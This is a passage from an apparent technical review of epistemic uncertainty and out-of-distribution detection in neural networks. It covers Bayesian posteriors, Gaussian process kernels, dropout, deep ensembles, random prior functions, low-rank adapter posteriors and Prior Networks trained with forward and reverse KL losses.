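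Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found such reversals in practice, but also the opposite trend. They trained fully connected networks of various sizes on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. Small networks trained on many images had lower mutual information on the house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images, which put the AUROC below 0.5. Fellaji and Pennerath did not explain this, but the mechanism in the table is one possible cause.

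Large networks also had an AUROC below 0.5 when trained on few images, but they detected the house numbers well when trained on many. This improvement with more data is contrary to the trend that Li and colleagues describe. Ensembles and dropout only approximate the posterior, so these results do not show what exact inference would have done.

### Labels that carry no information about other inputs

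Young constructs a case in which disagreement never shrinks. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and every training input is 0. A hidden bit J is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At input 0, the label is a fair coin flip regardless of J. At input 1, the label equals J.

A training set of n labels has probability (1/2)^n under either value of J, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability of each value at one half. At input 1, half of the sampled models assign probability 1 to label 0, and the other half assign probability 1 to label 1. The average prediction has entropy log 2 and each individual prediction has entropy zero, so the mutual information is log 2, or 0.693 nats, for every n. A single label from input 1 determines J and reduces the mutual information to zero.

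This is an ideal case for a detector with an exact posterior, although Young also proves that trained ensembles can lose the signal. At input 0, all sampled models predict an even split, so the mutual information is zero.

Young uses the construction to prove that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with the usual definition. All the uncertainty at input 1 is epistemic by the measure, because it is all mutual information. But more training data do not remove it, so none of it is epistemic by the definition. It would then have to be aleatoric if all uncertainty is one or the other, but the aleatoric term is zero.

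One could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. That agrees with Young's conclusion that reducibility depends on how data are acquired, but it fits poorly with the common practice of validating an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. This practice assumes that more of the same data should reduce the estimate.

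The result changes if even a small share of the training inputs come from the other region. Suppose that a share η of them are 1, and that labels there differ from J with probability ε. Writing h(ε) for the entropy of a prediction with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, the mutual information at input 1 starts at log 2 − h(ε). Young proves that after n training examples its expected value lies between two bounds:

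½ [log 2 − h(ε)] [1 − η(1 − 2ε)²]^n ≤ I ≤ [1 − η(1 − 2√(ε(1 − ε)))]^n

Both bounds fall geometrically with n, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. The table gives the expected mutual information when 1% of the training inputs come from the other region and 10% of the labels there are wrong.

| Training examples | Expected mutual information at input 1 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 |
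| 10 | 0.347 |
| 100 | 0.207 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

D'Angelo and Henning's definition of OOD includes inputs that are merely rare. In Young's example, input 1 stays equally rare, but the disagreement about it almost disappears after 1,000 examples. A large enough training set contains many examples of anything that makes up a fixed share of the data, so disagreement eventually stops indicating rarity.

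### Whether familiar data can increase the disagreement

Young also derives the value of one more observation, Z, for predicting the label y* at the query input. The expected fall in the mutual information between J and y* is

E[I(J; Z | D)] − E[I(J; Z | y*, D)]

The first term is the information Z provides about J, and the second is the information Z would provide about J if y* were already known. When in-distribution data provide no information about J, the first term is zero for any in-distribution Z, so the difference cannot be positive. On average, more in-distribution data therefore never reduce this mutual information and can increase it.

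Young shows that disagreement can increase with more training data, using a Gaussian process whose training inputs lie between −3 and 3. A hidden amplitude with two possible settings affects the size of the function outside that interval but not inside it. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the mutual information between the amplitude and the label at x = 4 rose from 0.01154 to 0.01446 nats. Training points near the edge of the interval help predict the function at x = 4 under each setting, which makes the two settings easier to tell apart there. At x = 8, the effect was too small to see.

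However, this increase would not help a detector that uses the mutual information score. Young's term covers only uncertainty about the amplitude, while functions sampled from the posterior also differ for a given amplitude. If J instead stands for all the parameters, Z and y* are independent once J is known, and the expected fall simplifies to

E[I(Z; y* | D)]

This is the information that the new label carries about the label at the query, which cannot be negative. The full mutual information score therefore never rises when averaged over datasets that the model itself could generate. It stays constant only if the new label carries no information about the query's label. In the two-function example, every label helps to predict the label at every other input, whereas in Young's construction, labels at input 0 carry no information about the label at input 1.

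### Uncertain parameters with a settled function

Parameters can also remain uncertain without causing any disagreement. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer when there is enough data to identify the function. Because reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function, the posterior covers every ordering, no matter how much data there is.

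A network with more units than it needs can also divide the work of one unit among several. For example, a single unit with an input weight and an output weight of 1 represents the function max(0, x). Two units can represent the same function if both weights of the first are √0.3 and both weights of the second are √0.7:

0.3 max(0, x) + 0.7 max(0, x) = max(0, x)

The squared weights add up to 2 in both versions, so both have the same density under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Rügamer shows that the shares, here 0.3 and 0.7, follow a Dirichlet distribution that does not narrow with more data. With one input feature and two units, every split is equally plausible.

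Rügamer checked the theory with simulated data from a network with five hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 training examples. As the number of examples grew, the predictions converged to the true function, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant.

### The condition for lasting disagreement

Doob's theorem, a classical result about Bayesian learning, helps to reconcile these cases. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives a version that assumes different parameter settings always imply different distributions of the data. Under this assumption, the posterior concentrates on the true setting as the data grow, for almost every true setting drawn from the prior. The data here are the training data, so the assumption fails when two settings match on the training distribution and differ only outside it.

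We can group parameter settings by the label probabilities they give on the training distribution. More data help identify the right group, but all settings within a group have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the prior. Disagreement on an unfamiliar input therefore remains with unlimited data only if the prior gives weight to settings that agree on the training distribution but differ on that input.

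| Case | Do the data identify the parameters? | Do the remaining settings differ on unfamiliar inputs? | Disagreement there with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions that differ everywhere | Yes | Only one remains | None |
| Young's hidden bit | No | Yes | log 2 |
| Reordered or split hidden units | No | No | None |

The collapse that Li and colleagues describe therefore occurs when the training data determine the whole function, but in a full network the data can leave more of the function undetermined. Suppose one hidden unit contributes v max(0, x − 5) to a network's output, with the threshold fixed at 5, and all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The unit is inactive on every training input, so the posterior over v equals its prior. If that prior is a standard Gaussian, the unit's contribution at x = 8 has a standard deviation of 3, whatever the size of the training set.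 But the unit contributes nothing at x = 4, which is also outside the training range.

The choice of kernel has a similar effect in Gaussian processes. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, show that under the RBF (Gaussian) kernel, the variance tends to zero everywhere as training inputs fill even a small region, although a single training input at x = 1 hardly changed the variance at x = 4. The kernel assumes that the function is analytic, so its values around any one point determine it completely. Choosing the length-scale from the data does not prevent the variance from collapsing.

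Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions. The simplest is exp(−‖x − x′‖/l). The table compares the variance at x = 2 under this kernel and the RBF kernel, after noise-free observations at equally spaced points from 0 to 1. The inputs are one-dimensional, and both length-scales are 1.

| Number of observations | RBF kernel | Simplest Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.547 | 0.865 |
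| 3 | 0.321 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.865 |
| 9 | 0.0004 | 0.865 |

Under this Matérn kernel, the variance at x = 2 depends only on the nearest observation, which remains at x = 1. In *Pointwise consistency of the kriging predictor with known mean and covariance functions*, Vazquez and Bect (2009) define the "no-empty-ball" property, which a detector needs here. When a Gaussian process has this property, its variance at an input tends to zero if and only if training inputs come arbitrarily close to that input. Vazquez and Bect prove that Gaussian processes with Matérn kernels have the property and those with the RBF kernel do not.

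Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs can collapse as training data grows, which limits when D'Angelo and Henning's description of RBF uncertainty as a constant minus p(x) applies. Label noise slows the collapse because extrapolating an analytic function relies on small differences between neighbouring values, which noise obscures.

The collapse over the whole input space also depends on the training inputs filling a region in every direction. Images often don't. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every digit. Under an RBF kernel with length-scale 1, an image one unit away from the space containing all the training images keeps a variance of at least 1 − exp(−1), or 0.63, however many digits the training set contains. This lower bound doesn't apply to an unfamiliar digit that uses only pixels that already vary in the training set.

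## What ensembles and other approximations of the posterior measure

The exact posterior may contain models that disagree about an unfamiliar input, but a detector can use that disagreement only if its samples include those models. For large networks, the samples usually come from small variations on ordinary training, so how much the samples disagree depends on the dropout rate, the random initialization and the length of training, as well as on the prior and the data.

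### How dropout and ensembles produce samples

Monte Carlo dropout gets its samples from a single trained network.

1. At every training step, set each unit's output to zero with some probability p, such as 0.2. Divide the remaining outputs by 1 − p so that their average stays the same.
2. After training, leave dropout on and pass the test input through the network several times.
3. Treat each pass, with its own random set of missing units, as the prediction of one sampled network.

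Dropout's Bayesian justification is that it performs variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this family as Bernoulli distributions, under which each unit is either present or absent. The forward passes would be exact posterior samples only if the posterior had this on-off form, with the chosen probability p.

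Dropout can match the posterior poorly, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the data follow y = 2.5x without noise, and dropout removes the input with probability 0.2. After training on squared error, the model uses a slope of 2.5 in 80% of passes and 0 in the rest. The slope has a standard deviation of 1 however many training examples there are, while an exact posterior would narrow around 2.5 as examples were added.

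Larger networks can do better because their units can compensate for one another. With squared error, the average loss at a training input is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions across passes. Training therefore reduces this variance on the training inputs. This is a reason to expect lower variance on familiar inputs, but nothing in the loss increases it on unfamiliar ones.

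A deep ensemble needs several complete training runs.

1. Draw random starting parameters.
2. Train the network on the full training set, taking the examples in random order.
3. Repeat with the same data and architecture but new random numbers, typically five to ten times.
4. Treat each finished network as one sample.

No step in training an ensemble draws from the posterior. The members would be posterior samples only if the share of training runs ending at each function matched that function's posterior probability. In the earlier example with two parameter settings, A had a posterior probability of 0.76 and B had 0.24. But if half of all random starts lead to B, about half of the ensemble will be B. Members also settle near the peaks of the posterior, so the ensemble leaves out most of the spread around each peak.

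*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that neither method explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. It adds that an ensemble gives a low uncertainty estimate when its members' predictions are highly correlated, even if they are all wrong.

### When training makes the members agree

Young proves two results about ensemble disagreement. One concerns networks that train on many simulated problems, each with its own small dataset. Given a dataset, the network learns to predict the label of a query input. Young uses the hidden-bit construction, in which the dataset contains no information about the bit that determines the query's label.

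The bit is 0 in half of the simulated problems and 1 in the other half, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is an even split between the two labels. Every member that trains for long enough converges to this prediction, so the members' disagreement vanishes. A posterior sample would instead correspond to one value of the bit and predict accordingly. The theorem requires that a single best predictor exists, that the network can represent it, and that training finds it.

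In Young's experiment, the query's label differed from the hidden bit 10% of the time. The correct mutual information was therefore log 2 − h(0.1), or 0.3681 nats, throughout training. Ensembles of eight small networks had a mutual information of 0.231 nats early in training, which came from their random initializations. By the end, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats. The average prediction was correct, but nearly all of the 0.693 nats of total uncertainty was counted as data uncertainty, when only 0.325 nats were.

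This result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary deep ensemble trained on one dataset. For example, if all training inputs are 0, the loss doesn't constrain the output at input 1, so the members have no common target there. Young therefore applies the theorem to predictors that learn across many tasks, including those that learn from examples in their input. Young's other result is more relevant to an ensemble trained once on one dataset.

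### When many solutions fit the data

That result concerns linear models, f(x) = xᵀw, with more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent reaches one that depends on where it started. Young assumes noiseless labels and starting weights drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance α². After training, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a query x* is

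α² ‖P_N x*‖², with P_N = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The rows of X are the training inputs, and the matrix P_N projects a vector onto the subspace orthogonal to all of them. Disagreement at x* therefore depends on how much of x* lies in directions absent from the training data.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 1) and label 2. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of (1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. Gradient descent from (0.6, −0.2) ends at (1.4, 0.6), and from (−0.5, 0.3) it ends at (0.6, 1.4). Both solutions predict 2 at the training input and 4 at (2, 2), but at (1, −1) they predict 0.8 and −0.8.

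Here P_N maps (a, b) to ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). The table shows the resulting variance for three starting scales.

| Query x* | P_N x* | Variance, α = 0.1 | Variance, α = 1 | Variance, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.02 | 2 | 18 |
| (4, −4) | (4, −4) | 0.32 | 32 | 288 |

Under a Gaussian prior with variance τ² for each weight, the exact posterior variance is τ² ‖P_N x*‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this, so the two match only when the starting scale α equals the prior scale τ. Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 training examples and ensembles of 256 members. The median relative error was 1.9% over starting scales that differed by a factor of several hundred.

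Young concludes that the disagreement reflects the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. This matters less for detection, because the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every query, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does and has the same AUROC. The wrong scale matters if someone needs the size of the uncertainty, or if the outputs go through a softmax, which can change the ranking. The factor can also differ between inputs if the weights have different starting variances, as they usually do across the layers of a real network.

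Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, use the same mathematics to produce posterior samples deliberately. They replace a trained network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters, then run gradient descent from random starting points around those parameters. They prove that the results are exact posterior samples for the linearised model in the limit of no label noise, provided that several parameter settings fit the targets equally well. The variance of the starting points serves as the prior variance, so setting it means choosing a prior.

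### Random prior functions

Young's formula assumes noiseless labels and no weight decay. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposes a method that also handles noise and regularisation. The paper studies programs that learn by trial and error and need to know which actions are worth exploring. For a linear model, each ensemble member trains as follows.

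1. Draw a weight vector w̃ from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise to every training label, with the same variance as the label noise.
3. Find the weights that fit the noisy labels while staying close to w̃. The penalty for distance from w̃ must have the strength that the prior implies.

The penalty anchors each member to its own draw from the prior, whereas ordinary weight decay pulls all members towards zero. An earlier example shows why both the noise and the anchor matter. The model is f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight and a noise variance of 0.01. The only training input is (1, 0), so the data constrain θ₁ but not θ₂.

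| Procedure | Variance of θ₁ | Variance of θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Fresh label noise, anchored to a prior draw | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Original labels, anchored to a prior draw | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Fresh label noise, weight decay towards zero | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Original labels, weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 |

The label noise produces nearly all the uncertainty about θ₁, and the anchor produces all of the uncertainty about θ₂. The anchor is essential for detecting inputs that differ from the training data in a new direction. The last row resembles the usual recipe for deep ensembles and matches their behaviour on the brightened corner pixels.

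A random prior function applies this idea to neural networks. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed network with random weights and a second network trained to make the sum fit the training labels. Far from the data, training does not force the second network to cancel the first, so the sums can differ between members.

The procedure gives exact posterior samples only for linear models with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian label noise of known variance, and only if training finds the minimum. Osband and his co-authors support its use in neural networks with simple experiments. They leave open what kinds of prior functions are appropriate and whether a program could learn them. The choice of prior function affects out-of-distribution detection, as the choice of any function-space prior does.

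### Variation from the data and from the training run

A trained network depends on both the training set and the random numbers used during training, but a deep ensemble varies only the random numbers. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, measured how much variation this leaves out. They generated data from a curve that oscillates steeply on the left, where noise is low, and flattens on the right, where noise is high. For each dataset size, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each from different random starts.

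The law of total variance splits the spread of the resulting 200 predictions at an input. Writing D for the dataset and γ for the random choices in training,

Var(f) = E_D[Var_γ(f)] + Var_D(E_γ[f])

The term E_D[Var_γ(f)] is the variance between networks trained on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. The term Var_D(E_γ[f]) is the variance between the average predictions for different datasets. A deep ensemble estimates only the variance between training runs on one dataset.

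With 100 training examples, the average total variance was 0.041 and the deep ensemble estimated 0.007. With 500 examples, the values were 0.013 and 0.004. Resampling the training set for each ensemble member gave average estimates of 0.006 and 0.003, still below the total variance.

Jiménez and colleagues also split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration. The total variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the training run and 0.0033 from the data. The deep ensemble's estimate was 0.0083, close to the variance from the training run. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) similarly finds that random variation in training appears to account for most of the epistemic uncertainty, and takes this as a partial justification for ensembles.

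Jiménez and colleagues' averages contradict their statement that every method they tested gave estimates below the total. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation gave 4.211 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 2.131, both far above the reference value of 0.041. With 500 examples, both were still above 0.3. The position paper attributes high Bayesian estimates on small datasets to a failure to learn the underlying function.

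The reference value is also not what a Bayesian posterior is meant to reproduce. A posterior is conditional on the dataset that was observed, while the reference averages over datasets that might have been. The difference matters for OOD detection, as a formula from Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, makes clear. For a linear model with weight decay of strength λ and constant noise variance σ², the variance that comes from label noise is

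σ² x*ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ x*, with Σ = XᵀX

If x* is at right angles to every training input, then Σx* = 0 and this variance is zero. In the table for random prior functions, fresh label noise with ordinary weight decay likewise gives θ₂ no variance. Drawing new training inputs adds no variance either if they also lack that direction. Adding the missing data component to an ensemble would therefore capture more of its uncertainty on familiar inputs, but it would not reveal this kind of unfamiliar input. Variation between random starts can reveal it if training preserves that variation.

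### Errors that every member shares

Jiménez and colleagues also stress bias, the difference between the average prediction and the truth. Disagreement measures how far the members are from their own average, so it does not detect an error they all share. Estimating the bias would require the true label probabilities, which are unknown. Adding members improves the estimate of the average but does not change the bias.

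In the simulation, regularisation kept the ensemble from learning the steep part of the curve, but the members mostly agreed there. With 500 training examples, the ensemble's mean prediction was off by 0.100 on average, while its variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.063.

The error appeared as data uncertainty instead of disagreement between the networks. Each network also estimated the noise variance, and the expected value of that estimate is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the prediction. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.3, the network learns a noise variance of 0.10. More training data reduced the disagreement even where the predictions remained wrong.

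Members of a classifier ensemble can share errors in the same way, for example by all mistaking the same dog for a truck. The simulation tested inputs within the range of the training data, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how often it affects OOD detection.

### Comparison with long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) obtained a reference posterior for networks of realistic size by using far more computation than any practical method could. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the entire training set at every step, instead of the small random batches used in ordinary training. According to *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on a statistics forum, the work involved 20-layer networks and 512 of Google's specialised AI processors.

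They checked the runs with a diagnostic that compares the variation between separate runs with the variation within each one. The forum discussion describes the values as mostly acceptable. Good values are necessary but not sufficient to show that the runs covered the posterior, because runs that all miss the same region will also agree.

The networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predicted ordinary test data better than standard training and deep ensembles did. The approximations that need less compute all made noticeably different predictions from the sampled networks, but deep ensembles came closer than mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate Gaussian to each parameter. A method not designed to approximate the posterior can therefore match its average prediction more closely than one that is. But this comparison covered only average predictions, and two collections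 of networks can have the same average even if predictions vary much more within one than within the other.

### Posteriors over part of a large model

Dropout and deep ensembles are difficult to apply to large pretrained models. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, notes that many of these models were trained without dropout and that keeping several copies of a model takes substantial resources. A common alternative is to fix most parameters and place a posterior over the rest.

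The simplest choice is to sample only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. If two inputs have identical features, each sampled last layer gives both inputs the same prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg list the lack of uncertainty about the features as a main limitation of the approach.

Wilson and colleagues compared posteriors over the last layer with posteriors over all parameters, using the linear approximation for both. Their tests included four pairs of image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Neither version was consistently better at separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whether the score was mutual information or the variance of the softmax outputs.

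Sampling only the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for all parameters. The AUROC for telling wrong predictions from right ones was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for all parameters, a difference within the variation between runs.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because both versions approximate the network around the same trained parameters. Neither includes networks with substantially different features, which separately trained ensemble members can learn. Deep ensembles were the strongest method in the image tests where they were practical to run.

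They also give a theoretical argument based on the marginal likelihood of very wide networks with random weights. In this analysis, the last layer is at a disadvantage only when training examples greatly outnumber the units in a layer, and in their experiments this disadvantage disappeared after training. However, a higher marginal likelihood can accompany worse detection, as in the periodic-kernel example, so the image tests are better evidence here.

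The other common choice is a low-rank adapter, which keeps a layer's pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed during fine-tuning and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, BA. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. A posterior over the adapter is therefore much easier to approximate. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of approximating this posterior.

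- Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around a trained adapter, using the curvature of the loss.
- BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A during fine-tuning.
- ScalaBL learns a Gaussian over only r numbers, where r is the rank. They rescale the r directions that connect A to B.
- TFB adds noise to a trained adapter and increases it as far as possible without reducing performance on familiar examples by more than a chosen tolerance.

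These methods measure different things. Under TFB, the spread depends on how much noise the model tolerates, which need not match the width of the posterior. Under ScalaBL, a layer input that A maps to zero produces the same output in every sample, whereas under BLoB the outputs still differ because there is noise in A. In all four methods, the posterior is conditional only on the fine-tuning data and omits uncertainty about the pretrained weights.

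Samplawski and colleagues tested these methods on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on models that also accept images. On the usual text benchmarks, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, was competitive. It divides the logits by one number, fitted on separate data, so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Fine-tuning can improve little on many of these benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 0.912 to 0.918. On another benchmark, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

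The test closest to OOD detection added noise to medical images. On images that the model misclassified under the strongest noise, most of the Bayesian methods had higher predictive entropy than ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on noisy images doesn't mean that a score ranks them above clean ones. Predictive entropy also measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't isolate the disagreement among the sampled adapters.

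Active learning provides stronger evidence that the disagreement is informative. The Bayesian methods used mutual information to choose which examples to label, and all except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower log loss than the single-adapter methods, which used entropy.

Other papers from 2026 also report gains in calibration or error prediction. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared its adapter posterior with a Laplace approximation fitted after training. The Laplace approximation was better calibrated on familiar data and under small shifts, but the adapter posterior did better on three of four subjects under large shifts. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) let the noise in the adapter depend on the input. For predictions of an electronic property of porous crystals, its uncertainty estimates correlated more strongly with the model's errors than those of an ensemble of adapters. This correlation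 is only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution detection, because a model can make errors on familiar inputs and answer unfamiliar ones correctly.

Sommer and Rügamer also favour sampling only part of a large model. They think epistemic uncertainty is well defined when the model chooses between given answers, but that its benefits for open-ended text are still unclear. Many continuations of a text can be valid, so the output varies even when there is no uncertainty about the probabilities.

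## Training a network to output the distribution, with outlier examples

Whether sampled networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior, the architecture and the approximation to the posterior. In 2018 Malinin and Gales instead trained a single network, called a Prior Network, to output the distribution over predictions directly. They chose what that distribution should look like for each kind of input. An ordinary training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, so they added outlier examples, inputs from another source on which the network learns to be uncertain.

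### The loss and its targets

Ordinary training cannot produce the desired shapes, because cross-entropy depends only on the mean of the Dirichlet, not its precision. Multiplying every α by a constant changes the precision but not the mean, and with α_k = exp(z_k), it adds the same number to every logit. The derivative of the loss with respect to z_k is the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the correct class. These derivatives sum to zero, so the gradient does not push all the logits up or down together. The precision may still drift as the network learns the class probabilities, but the loss does not tie it to how familiar an input is.

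Malinin and Gales therefore replaced cross-entropy with a loss in two parts:

L(θ) = E_in[KL(Dir(μ|α̂) ‖ p(μ|x,θ))] + E_out[KL(Dir(μ|α̃) ‖ p(μ|x,θ))]

E_in averages over the training inputs and E_out over the outlier examples. The target α̂ is a sharp Dirichlet in the corner of the correct class. The target α̃ is flat, with every parameter equal to 1, so all predictive categoricals are equally plausible. The KL divergence between two Dirichlets has a closed form, so the loss can be computed without sampling.

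The sharp target requires a mean and a precision. Malinin and Gales use a smoothed mean, which gives each wrong class a small probability ε and the correct class 1 − (K − 1)ε, where K is the number of classes. They avoid probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 because Dirichlet parameters must be positive, and a target concentrated at a corner of the simplex makes the loss hard to minimise. With three classes, ε = 0.01 and a precision of 100, the target for "cat" is Dirichlet(98, 1, 1).

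The designer sets the target precision by hand. In the experiments, it was 1,000 for MNIST and the SVHN house numbers, and 100 for CIFAR-10. Training on SVHN and CIFAR-10 also included a cross-entropy loss.

### The 2018 experiments

Malinin and Gales trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on synthetic points in a plane, drawn from three Gaussian classes. When the classes were well apart, the entropy of the average prediction and the differential entropy of the Dirichlet were both low near the data and high elsewhere. When the classes overlapped heavily, the entropy of the average prediction was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it could not distinguish the two cases. The differential entropy stayed low over the whole training region and rose outside it.

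They then tested networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table compares the AUROC of three scores.

| Unfamiliar test images | Plain network, entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.837 | 0.985 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.914 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes of objects) | 0.887 | 0.869 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.872 | 0.857 | 0.958 |

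The Prior Network did better than the other two in every comparison, but it was the only one trained on outliers, which were CIFAR-100 photographs. The last row therefore tests it on new images from that dataset. Malinin and Gales describe LSUN and TinyImageNet as visually much closer to CIFAR-10 than SVHN's house numbers are, and CIFAR-100 photographs are a reasonable stand-in for both. The network did best on SVHN, which is the most distant from the training outliers.

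The network trained on SVHN used CIFAR-10 as its outliers, and it scored at least 0.998 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, LSUN and TinyImageNet. The outliers for MNIST were synthetic images from factor analysis, a simple model that turns 50 random numbers into an image. Increasing the variance of those numbers pushed the images towards the edge of the region that real digits occupy. The MNIST network separated MNIST from OMNIGLOT, a collection of handwritten characters, with an AUROC of 1.000, but a plain network already reached 0.988.

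These datasets contain few ambiguous images, so Malinin and Gales created some by adding strong Gaussian noise to the MNIST inputs during training and testing.

| Score | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, entropy | 0.988 | 0.584 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.993 | 0.791 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 0.995 | 0.223 |

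Detection using differential entropy barely changed, which is the strongest result in the 2018 paper. But detection using the mutual information of the same Dirichlets fell far below chance, so the noisy digits must generally have had higher mutual information than the unfamiliar characters.

### Reversing the KL divergence

A year later, Malinin and Gales identified a fault in the loss that can account for this. Ideally, every training input would come with a target Dirichlet, but real data give each input only one label. Suppose an image is so noisy that cat, dog and horse are equally likely labels. Across many such images, a third of the targets are sharply peaked at "cat", a third at "dog" and a third at "horse". On average, the loss compares the network's output with a mixture of the three, which has a peak in every corner of the triangle.

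The 2018 loss uses the forward KL divergence, from the target to the network's output. This divergence is very large when the target has density where the output has almost none, so the output must cover all three peaks. A Dirichlet can do this only if its parameters fall below 1. The output then represents conflict between confident predictions, when it should represent confidence in an even split.

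The remedy is to swap the two distributions and minimise KL(p(μ|x,θ) ‖ target). Averaging this reverse divergence over the labels multiplies the target densities together, each raised to the power of its label's probability, instead of adding them. The log density of a Dirichlet is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant, so the product is another Dirichlet whose parameters are the averages of the originals. If the target has β + 1 for the correct class and 1 for the others, the averaged target is

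α_k = 1 + β P(y = k | x)

where P(y = k | x) is the true label probability. For the noisy image, this gives a single peak in the middle of the triangle. The table shows the best Dirichlet under each loss for β = 100, in nats.

| Input and loss | Parameters | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, either loss | (1, 1, 1) | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| Even three-way ambiguity, forward KL | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.659 | −4.18 |
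| Even three-way ambiguity, reverse KL | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.010 | −3.46 |

Under forward KL, the ambiguous input has higher mutual information than the outlier but lower differential entropy. This matches the noisy MNIST results, where mutual information failed and differential entropy succeeded. Under reverse KL, both scores are higher for the outlier. Malinin and Gales saw the same pattern on two-dimensional data with three overlapping classes, where they sampled outliers from a thin shell around the data. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data, while with reverse KL it was low throughout the training region.

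Forward KL also harmed classification. Without the additional cross-entropy loss, its error rate on CIFAR-10 was 14.7%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 7.5% for reverse KL. With mutual information as the score, reverse KL raised the AUROC from 0.916 to 0.957 on LSUN and from 0.924 to 0.957 on TinyImageNet. An ensemble of five networks, trained without outliers, scored 0.932 on LSUN and 0.903 on TinyImageNet.

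For a given β, the target is less sharp when there are more classes. With β = 100 and ten classes, the target gives the correct class a mean probability of 101/110, or 0.92. With 100 classes, this falls to 101/200, or 0.505, because the wrong classes together hold 99 pseudo-counts. Malinin and Gales used β = 100 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so their target was much less sharp for CIFAR-100.

### A multi-peaked target for outliers

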